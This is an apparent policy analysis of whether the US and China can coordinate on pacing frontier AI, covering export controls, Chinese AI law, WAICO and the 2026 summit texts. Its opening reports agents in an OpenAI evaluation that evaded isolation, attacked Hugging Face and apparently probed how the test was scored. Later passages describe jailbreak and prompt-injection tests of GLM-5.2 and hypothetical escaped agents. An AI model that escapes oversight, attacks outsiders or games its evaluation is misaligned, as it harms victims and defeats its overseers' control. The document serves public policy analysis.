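The case for spillover rested on hypothetical accidents until a real one occurred in July 2026. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and investigated the incident, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded in its report of 26 August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

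Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the swarm's limited capability kept the harm small, and that a stronger swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a guess, and Amodei heads a rival company, Anthropic, although he adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened there. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, cited incidents at both companies when he called for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

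Sacks, the former AI czar, says that the prospect of legal liability already gives developers a reason to prevent behaviour like the break-in. The New Indian Express replies that liability works only after the damage, and that customers' choices do not protect outsiders such as the victims, who were not OpenAI's customers. Liability would work even less well across a border, because an American hospital that lost its records to a system run from Hangzhou would have little hope of collecting damages in a Chinese court.

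Still, the break-in is better evidence for having safety standards than for needing China to share them. An American company ran the agents, and an American rule could have covered the evaluation. But if Chinese models are four to eight months behind, Chinese developers would have agents of similar ability between November 2026 and March 2027. If they published the weights, anyone could run such a swarm on rented chips, and no developer could switch it off.

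### What the calls of 2026 ask of China

On 28 July employees of the leading American developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures when the blogger thezvi reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and nearly 1,400 by mid-September. The programmer Simon Willison lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among those who signed. The signatories want the American government to support "an international effort" to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Thezvi stresses that they are asking for preparation for a slowdown, not for one to begin.

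The letter does not name China, but its signatories write that each company "and country" is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which extends the competition argument from firms to governments. Fortune (2026) calls the language careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the regulatory climate. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan, two researchers at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, read three claims into the letter: that companies are close to automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good response. All three could be true even if China had no AI industry. Fist and Khan want Washington to begin with measures that would have few downsides if the fears proved wrong.

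Amodei discusses China at more length in his September essay, which proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Developers in democracies would then agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, and without needing to wait for the other steps, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". For China, he sets out four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

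But Amodei does not make American restraint conditional on China's agreement. He asks only that it stay within the American lead, which he wants to protect. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backs restrictions on chips and chip-making equipment for China, stronger protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorized distillation. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger", partly because Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies were taking care to prevent. He went further in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and restated the third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

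The two halves of this policy work against each other. If Beijing believes that Washington is offering a joint limit on the pace of AI development in order to keep Chinese companies in second place, it has little reason to accept. Amodei would presumably answer that without the lead Washington could not safely slow down at all, with or without Beijing, and both points can be true.

Before the leaders' September meeting, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, urged both governments to share their concerns about losing control of advanced models and to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of development, though it did not expect a treaty.

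In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) put agreement with China at a later stage. Leicht would have the American industry first agree on what a measured pace means and how to check it. The government would then make the agreement binding so that no company could defect, and international rules would follow. Singer notes that Beijing has rejected the idea of slowing down, but thinks its position may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. In the game above, Beijing would then raise its estimate of the disaster from 20 points towards 40.

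Everyone here wants China involved eventually. Nobody claims that American standards are useless until China signs.

### Whether the leader can go first

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* goes further and argues that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate AI. Whether that works depends on how long the American lead is, how long regulation would delay American AI, and how China makes its progress.

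If American developers stopped improving their models for six months while a Chinese developer kept advancing independently, the Chinese developer would gain six months, measured in progress at the normal pace. A four-month American lead would become a two-month Chinese lead, and an eight-month American lead would shrink to two months. If both sides moved at the same speed after the pause, the Americans would not regain those six months.

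If a developer depends entirely on copying, and reproduces each American model after a delay equal to the lead, it spends the pause copying the American models that are already out. If the lead was four months, it catches up after four months and then has nothing left to copy. If the lead was eight months, it still has old models to copy when the pause ends, and is two months behind, just like the independent developer. But once it has copied those, it has to wait for new American models, so the lead grows back to its old length.

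| American lead, in months | Before the pause | After a six-month pause | Eight months after restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent follower | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| Independent follower | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Copying follower | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Copying follower | 8 | 2 | 8 |

Real Chinese developers are somewhere in between. A developer that copied American work but could advance at half speed on its own would turn a four-month lag into a one-month lead by the end of the pause. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind now and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American work, which includes using distillation, cheaper second-hand training data, published research and stolen secrets. On those figures, a six-month pause would bring the two countries close to level, with at most a small Chinese lead.

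Few people propose a complete stop, which would give up more of the American lead than any other way of slowing down. Limits on computing power would reduce the lead less than they seem to, because each step up in ability takes several times more compute. ChinaTalk cites an Institute for Progress estimate that America's 16-fold advantage in compute should give it a lead of about 13 months if nobody copied. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount to the lead, American companies could halve their compute and lose a little over three months of it.

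Holding finished models back for longer tests may not shrink the American lead if Chinese developers rely on copying American models, since they would also wait longer for new models to learn from. Washington has already tried this on a small scale. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. But delaying release does not make a laboratory's internal work safer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test, so a longer wait before release would not have stopped them.

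A long pause is risky because a government cannot be sure how large its lead is. A country that paused for six months would stay ahead if its lead were eight months, but could fall behind if it were only four. Even the eight-month lead is safe only if the follower keeps to its usual pace, and a follower that saw a chance to catch up might put everything it had into doing so. A very large lead is dangerous for a different reason. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

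A lead, however, only postpones spillover. American standards would cover the strongest systems, which probably carry most of the danger in any given month. But a Chinese developer that can reach the same level by its own work, or from models already published, will get there four to eight months later even if every American laboratory stops today. The company and the Chinese government will then decide whether and how to test the system, secure it and release its weights.

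## What China's government, companies and researchers want

The best guide to those decisions is what China has asked of other countries since 2023 and what it already requires of its own companies. Beijing wants AI to remain under human control, and it wants the United States to lift its restrictions on chip exports. It has made both demands in the same documents from the start, which is largely why outsiders disagree about whether it is sincere about human control.

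### What Beijing asks of other countries

Most of the Chinese position goes back to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Xi announced it on 18 October 2023, a day after Washington tightened its controls on chip exports. The initiative calls on developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and proposes testing AI systems according to their risk. It calls for developing countries to have more influence and supports UN talks about an international institution to govern AI. It also claims an equal right to develop AI for every country, whatever its social system, and opposes disrupting the supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures", China's usual phrase for American sanctions and export controls.

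The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in July 2025, has 13 points, mostly about development: data centres, open-source software, shared data, energy and training for poorer countries. Under the tenth point, on safety, China asks for timely risk assessments, shared information about threats and an emergency response to them. It makes a more practical suggestion under help for developing countries: "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", through which countries would accept one another's tests. Washington and Beijing could adopt a similar arrangement, so that developers would have to pass only one set of tests. The plan sets no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI, and its second point encourages "bold experimentation".

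Chinese officials repeated these demands throughout the autumn of 2026. Xi said at the White House on 24 September that the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). A month later his foreign minister, Wang Yi, told two American visitors that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). Advocates of shared standards want much the same, but Wang did not say what the rules would contain.

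The two governments disagree about where to negotiate such rules. On 28 September a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, whether the new AI dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI globally. Guo replied that the UN should be the main channel, though China would keep talking to the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). A few days earlier, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

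China presents access to technology as a matter of fairness to poorer countries. Guo said on 26 October that every country should acquire the basic capacity to develop AI for itself, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. China has its own interest in this principle, because American controls deny it the best chips. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that looser chip controls were one of Xi's main requests at the September summit. On 13 November Wang asked for more dialogue on AI with the United States and objected to treating too much of technology as a security question (VOV, *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI*, 2026, a Vietnamese report). Three days later another Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, responded to a declaration on AI by the United States and nine other countries. She said nobody should draw ideological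 lines in AI or form closed groups, according to the Chinese outlet Jiemian.

China's official position on slowing AI development is less explicit than many reports suggest. When a reporter asked about Amodei's September essay, Guo answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report. The Bulgarian site Vesti.bg, drawing on Bloomberg, took this as a rejection of a slowdown, but the quoted words don't mention the pace of development and apply at least as well to Amodei's wish to keep chips from China. The state-run *Global Times* called that part of the essay a "Cold War playbook". Trump has said that China, like him, wants to leave AI as it is. Beijing has not said this publicly, but it has never proposed a cap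 or a pause, and Vesti.bg describes it as unwilling to accept outside limits on development.

### The organization in Shanghai

China's main institutional project is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The government proposed it in July 2025 as a response to the Global South and a way to narrow the gap in access to AI (Global Times, 2025). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). They included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela (The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more that signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia. No member of the G7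 or the European Union was an original signatory.

By November there were 38 founding members. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, in a decision published by Beijing Daily, and Guo said China was the first country to ratify it. Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to the Russian agency Tatar-inform. It isn't clear whether the agreement is in force yet. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that it took effect on 26 November, but gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting it. Members have already held a first meeting in Beijing.

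WAICO's stated purpose is to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Guo described its work more narrowly, as practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South (Yicai, a Chinese business outlet), which sounds more like a development agency than a safety regulator. The conference where Xi launched WAICO also produced one action plan on AI cooperation and development and another on ethical governance, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

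Iran's delegation at the Beijing meeting proposed that WAICO set up a department for AI ethics. It also asked for affordable access to computing power and models, and warned against coercive measures, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Members that want chips and models from China have little reason to demand strict conditions on either.

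António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). His approval helps Beijing answer the objection that it wants the UN to be the main channel yet has set up a separate body in China's largest city. An opinion article, The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, argues that WAICO can influence how the world uses AI without formal authority. In November China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, relaying the *South China Morning Post*, reports that observers see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, Trump's initiative to protect AI and chip supply chains from China. American membership therefore seems very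 unlikely.

### What Chinese law already requires

China regulates AI services for the public more closely than the American federal government does. Trump was wrong about these services when he told Fox News in September that "China doesn't have guardrails", that "President Xi is the guardrail" and that you can do anything in China. Yeni Şafak reported the remarks in *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*.

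| Chinese measure | Date | What it covers | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI | In force August 2023 | Security assessment and registration of public services that could influence opinion | Content |
| Labelling rules | In force September 2025 | Visible labels and hidden markers on AI-made text, images, sound and video | Content |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | A general duty on the state to monitor AI risks and supervise safety | Unspecified |
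| Rules on human-like AI | In force July 2026 | Chatbots that act as companions | Users' welfare |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Published September 2025 | Advice to developers, users and regulators | Content and catastrophic risk |

The Interim Measures have the greatest effect on developers. A 2024 technical standard sets out how a company should test a chatbot before registering the service. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It also needs a set of questions the model should refuse, of which the model must refuse at least 95%, and a set it should answer, of which it may refuse no more than 5%. The second limit prevents a developer from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

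The list of 31 risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. It also includes discrimination, breaches of privacy and the theft of trade secrets. A model could pass this test and still be able to break into a bank's computer systems. The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. The measures would therefore not cover an internal experiment like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

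In December 2025, Chinese regulators proposed draft rules on human-like AI. Companion chatbots would have to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and a human would have to take over the conversation when a user threatens suicide. These rules would restrict a popular product, but they have little to do with catastrophic risk.

Framework 2.0, published by the national standards committee TC260 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, deals with catastrophic risk most directly. It warns that AI could spread knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and that advanced systems might escape human control. It recommends that people keep the power to intervene at critical points. It also proposes five grades of risk, based on where a system operates, how capable it is and how many people use it. None of this is binding, although TC260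 can turn its advice into standards, as it did with the chatbot test. Chinese developers have no general legal duty to show that a model can't help to make a weapon before they publish its weights.

Trump is therefore closer to the truth about the most dangerous abilities, although the US government also relies mostly on voluntary promises there. He is also partly right about Xi, because the Communist Party can stop a company's project without waiting for a law, which is a kind of guardrail. But foreign governments can't inspect that guardrail or know when the party would use it.

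### What Chinese developers do

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance of China, a government-backed trade body. They promised to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models before release, publish information about risks and study the dangers of frontier systems. These promises resemble those of Western companies, but the alliance can't punish a company for breaking them.

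Z.ai had gone further in May 2024, when it agreed at an international summit in Seoul to publish, by February 2025, the level of risk at which it would stop developing or releasing a model. It missed the deadline. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published the most detailed Chinese framework in July 2025. It has "yellow lines", which signal that a model needs stronger safeguards, and "red lines", which a model must not cross. The lines cover dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Commercial developers don't have to use the framework.

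The best recent evidence on safeguards in a Chinese model is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June 2026, and CAISI thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The results were mixed:

| What CAISI tested | How GLM-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| 30 openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most, even with the most effective of 30 public tricks for getting round safeguards |
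| 10 tasks in which an agent builds a working attack on browser software | Refused none |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more often and in more detail than US models, but less often than other Chinese models |
| Attempts to hijack the model through emails, calendars and documents | Resisted every public attack; weaker than closed US models against attacks designed for it |

GLM-5.2 refuses to help with hacking when a user announces a criminal purpose, but helps when the same kind of work looks like an ordinary technical task. Safeguards that depend on users admitting what they are doing won't stop a careful criminal. But refusals can also hurt defenders, because security engineers build attacks to find out what needs repair. Roytburg reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that closed American models had blocked his team's requests during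 the July break-in, so the team used an open Chinese model to defend itself.

CAISI tested the American models with their developers' full protections, including separate filters that screen requests and answers. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai may add to its online service, so part of the gap comes from comparing a protected service with an unprotected model. But GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the unprotected version. The biology test measured whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct, so it doesn't show how much GLM-5.2 would help someone make a weapon.

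Because GLM-5.2's weights are open, CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. GLM-5.2 still seems better protected than the DeepSeek models CAISI tested in 2025, but the tests differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Z.ai published no safeguard results of its own for GLM-5.2, although the industry has promised openness.

### The scientists

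Some of China's leading computer scientists are more worried about AI than their government says it is. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety. These meetings have brought Chinese and Western researchers together since 2023. Xue Lan, who has led the Chinese government's expert committee on AI governance, has also taken part.

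In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross: copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own, and deceiving its makers about its abilities. In Venice that September, they asked governments to prepare for emergencies together and to develop ways of checking one another's safety claims. In Shanghai in July 2025, they said developers should provide evidence that powerful systems are safe before releasing them, and called for red lines that governments could verify.

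This goes well beyond Beijing's official position. In October 2025, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, went further and signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. No Chinese government document has endorsed such a ban.

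It is hard to tell how much influence these scientists have. Xi wrote to Yao in June 2024 to praise his teaching and research, and some of the dialogues' language about risk has since appeared in official texts such as Framework 2.0. But the people who join such meetings already worry about the risks, and they don't necessarily speak for researchers at DeepSeek or Moonshot.

### Whether Beijing means it

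The Chinese leadership may truly fear losing control of AI. The party has spent decades controlling information, so it has good reason to fear software that nobody controls. Xi spoke of unprecedented risks at a Politburo study session in April 2025 and asked for early warning and emergency response systems. TC260 also issued Framework 2.0 in English, but wrote it mainly for Chinese developers and regulators, who don't need persuading about chip controls. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the state security minister, called for China to build its AI risk management system faster.

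But "control" means more than one thing in these statements. Vesti.bg reports that Chen was worried about political security and ideological stability as well as critical infrastructure. A chatbot that criticizes the party and a swarm of agents that hijacks computers would both count as out of control by this standard, but only the swarm threatens other countries. Strict censorship is therefore weak evidence that Beijing would cooperate to prevent a catastrophe.

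The other reading is that Beijing talks about safety to weaken American controls and win over other countries. Beijing released the 2023 initiative, which includes an objection to coercive measures, a day after new chip restrictions. When Xi opened the Shanghai conference in July 2026, he warned against "overstretching the national security concept", which The Business Times interprets as a rebuke of American policy. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, told the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety must not become a way of denying technology. Xi's remark at the White House about human control required no concession from him. Roytburg also points out that it closely matched what speakers had told the council the day before, and that it let Beijing appear as the responsible party while Trump resisted limits.

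Chinese leaders probably believe the danger is real, but don't yet think it urgent enough to give up growth, influence or their chance of catching up. Beijing has given its own developers technical advice about losing control of their systems, which it would have little reason to do if it wanted only chips and allies. But it hasn't required them to test for dangerous biological knowledge before they publish a model's weights, as it probably would have if it were mainly afraid of a catastrophe. American leaders behave in much the same way, and the *Global Times* suspects Amodei of the same motive that Americans see in Xi.

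Better evidence would be a step that requires China to give something up, such as holding back the weights of a strong model for safety tests or accepting a limit while the chip controls remain. There is no public sign of either. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised the difficulty for Beijing, asking what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to the most advanced computing power.

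## Narrow agreements and what the two governments have settled so far

As long as Washington keeps its chip controls and Beijing objects to them, an agreement on AI safety probably has to require only small concessions from each government. Many analysts think that such agreements are possible and that bigger ones are not. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, published in TIME before the September summit, Campbell (2026) wrote that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that the leaders might have an opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) makes a similar forecast but cautions against ruling the two leaders out. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, were more pessimistic and expected little agreement.

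### What a narrow agreement could cover

The case for narrow agreements starts from risks that threaten both countries. *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, a September opinion article in The Indian Express, argues that both governments would like AI that finds security flaws or strengthens their own hacking. But neither wants criminals to have it, and neither wants a system acting on its own to set off an international crisis. The risk of such a crisis is greatest when the system is powerful and fast and nobody can tell what its owners intended.

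Suppose AI agents escape from a test at an American laboratory and break into a Chinese power company. The company's engineers see an attack from rented servers in several countries. American spies or a criminal gang could be behind it, or nobody may have ordered it, and Beijing may have only hours to decide whether to retaliate. Washington could call to name the laboratory, list the servers and say when the laboratory will shut the agents down. If the attack stops at that time, Beijing has some evidence that the story is true, though not proof, since a government could also pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. Without the call, Beijing would have to guess who was responsible.

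The two governments share fewer fears than their speeches suggest. In The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says American companies worry about a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI until people lose control. Chinese companies have less computing power and think that point is a long way off. Beijing is more worried that AI could help start a mass movement against the Communist Party. An agenda both sides could accept would therefore leave out the feedback loop, the danger that most alarms many American researchers, and concentrate on hacking, accidents and weapons. That might suit Washington too. According to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, the Trump administration has narrowed the government's work on AI standards to cybersecurity and alignment (making AI do what its makers intend), two areas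 where officials recognize that a catastrophe could threaten national security.

Supporters also argue that some rules would leave each country's position in the race unchanged. In September, David Sacks said of a slowdown that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). But a warning about an accident doesn't slow anyone's training. It does have a small drawback, because a government that reports what its escaped agents did also reveals what they can do. The Indian Express considers incident notification the most feasible kind of agreement. It puts common testing methods second, partly because they could help the two sides agree on how much hacking ability makes a model dangerous.

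The last argument for small agreements is that they get the two sides used to talking. Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be "near impossible" but that Trump and Xi could create political space simply by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), another opinion article, recommends that each side learn enough about the other's fears and precautions to stop suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness. It cites a finding by Concordia AI, the Beijing consultancy, that only five of China's ten leading developers had reported safety test results alongside any release in the past year, which leaves plenty to learn about Chinese precautions.

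China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues for moving quickly because the two countries have only about two dozen frontier laboratories between them, most with ties to the state, and coordination will become harder as commercial networks grow.

### The hotline and the rules at sea

Supporters of narrow agreements can point to two from the Cold War. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link "for use in time of emergency". They did not define an emergency, but they promised to deliver messages promptly to each other's leaders, and in an annex they specified the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the teleprinters at each end. The link opened on 30 August, ten weeks after the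 signing. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* during the Six-Day War of 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading to the area to investigate.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 set rules for how American and Soviet warships behaved near each other, but neither navy gave up any ships or weapons. Their warships had often shadowed each other at close range, and in May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations and not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at its ships. The two navies met every year to go through complaints. Dangerous encounters became rarer but did not stop, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

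The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 resembles the hotline. An AI counterpart to the naval rules might require developers to keep hacking tests off the open internet, but the two governments have announced nothing like it. Such rules would be harder to enforce than the naval ones, because the victim of a hacking agent may know that somebody broke the rules without knowing who. A captain could see who was aiming at him, so the navies managed without the inspectors that later missile treaties needed.

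### From Bletchley to Beijing, 2023 to May 2026

Both governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, at a summit in England, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. They also promised to work together on identifying risks but left each country to make its own rules. In 2024 each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly. But at the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States refused to endorse the closing statement, which China had endorsed.

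Direct talks began in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Joe Biden and Xi agreed to them the previous November. The officials issued no joint text. According to the two governments' separate summaries, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese protested against American restrictions. A column in Townhall (2026), a conservative American outlet, says the meeting "produced nothing because there was no leverage" and that Washington now has some. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, Bessent similarly said that the United States could hold AI talks with China because "we are in the lead". But American models led in 2024 too, so a lead can't fully explain why the talks returned. ORF Middle East's *Chips without architecture* also faults Bessent's reasoning, because cooperation that depends on a lead may change whenever the lead does.

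Biden and Xi reached one agreement, in Lima in November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and each government included this in its written summary of the meeting. The agreement is not a treaty and has no means of verification, but it concerns a single decision that both governments can identify, and neither had much to gain by handing that decision to a machine.

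Official talks on AI safety remained suspended for about two years after Geneva. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to begin their own talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). Trump said in an interview after their meeting that they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, found "a mutually useful ambiguity" in what the two governments wrote down. The White House presented the summit as a set of practical deals and Beijing presented it as a doctrine for the relationship, so they meant different things by the "stability" they both claimed.

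Progress was slow over the summer. In July the two sides were planning to hold the first AI dialogue of Trump's presidency in September, before Xi's visit to Washington (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026)). Trump accused China of stirring up American opposition to data centres, and his advisers still disagreed about whether to negotiate with China.

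### The September texts

The dialogue took place in New York the weekend before the summit, as part of trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Economic officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Bessent concentrated on the incident channel, which some people compared to the Cold War's "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Korea Times had recommended keeping AI talks apart from the economic contest so that neither side could use a shared danger as a bargaining chip, but here the same teams dealt with both.

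The White House published its account late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published China's list of eight points the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The American wording below comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which quotes the passage on AI.

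| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
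| Incident channel | They "agreed to establish" one for SI incidents | They "agree to establish" one for AI incidents |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | No mention |

The two texts match closely in substance. The most visible difference is the name, but it matters least because American officials use "SI" for AI in general. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, a Chinese spokesperson said that Beijing attached importance to the American position and respected Washington's choice of wording. This politely let Washington use the term without Beijing adopting it.

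The dates could matter more. A session in October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one. The Korea Times suggests that the "next exchange" was the meeting Trump and Xi already planned to hold in Shenzhen. If so, both governments could count a conversation between the leaders as a session of the dialogue, even if the technical experts needed to compare tests or define an incident weren't there. Neither the Chinese list nor the American passage on AI schedules anything after November.

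The promises are modest, and neither text defines "incident". The governments did not list the early warnings discussed in New York as a separate commitment, though the channel may be meant for them.

China's text also says that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", but it does not explain how the memorandum would fit with the AI channel. An attack by software on a military network could concern both, so officials would need to know in advance which line to use.

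Trump played down the AI talks even as his government announced their results. According to Al Bayan, he told reporters that the leaders had not spent much time on the subject, and that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead. If he meant that, he saw the talks as part of the competition between the two countries.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

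Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. Accounts of what they agreed about AI differ.

In its written summary, China promises greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Xinhua reported separately that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. In the part of that report Rediff quotes, Xi does not mention weapons or armies, so he could have meant military AI, a system that escapes human control, or a chatbot that criticizes the Communist Party.

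Trump called the result "joint guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news aggregator's report, describes an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" and says that Trump did not explain what "superintelligence" meant. The report is weak evidence that the two governments agreed to anything beyond what the other accounts describe.

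Trump also told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen what kind of regulation he opposed, but transcriptions of the remark differ. Hindustan Times has "robust regulation", while VOA, the American government's broadcaster, has "globalist regulation". VOA's version fits his September speech to the UN better. It would also leave more room for an agreement with Xi, since a deal between two governments need not involve a global body.

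Only Bessent described a rule for military AI. He told CNBC on 20 November what the leaders had agreed, but he described it in three ways, which AsiaOne reports in full. He said first that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These would allow different things:

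| Example | Humans in "any" decision | No autonomy in "major" actions | No "major" operation launched without a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's defences shoot down an incoming missile automatically | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| A general orders an offensive in which drones choose their own targets | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed |
| An officer approves 100 targets chosen by software in ten minutes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

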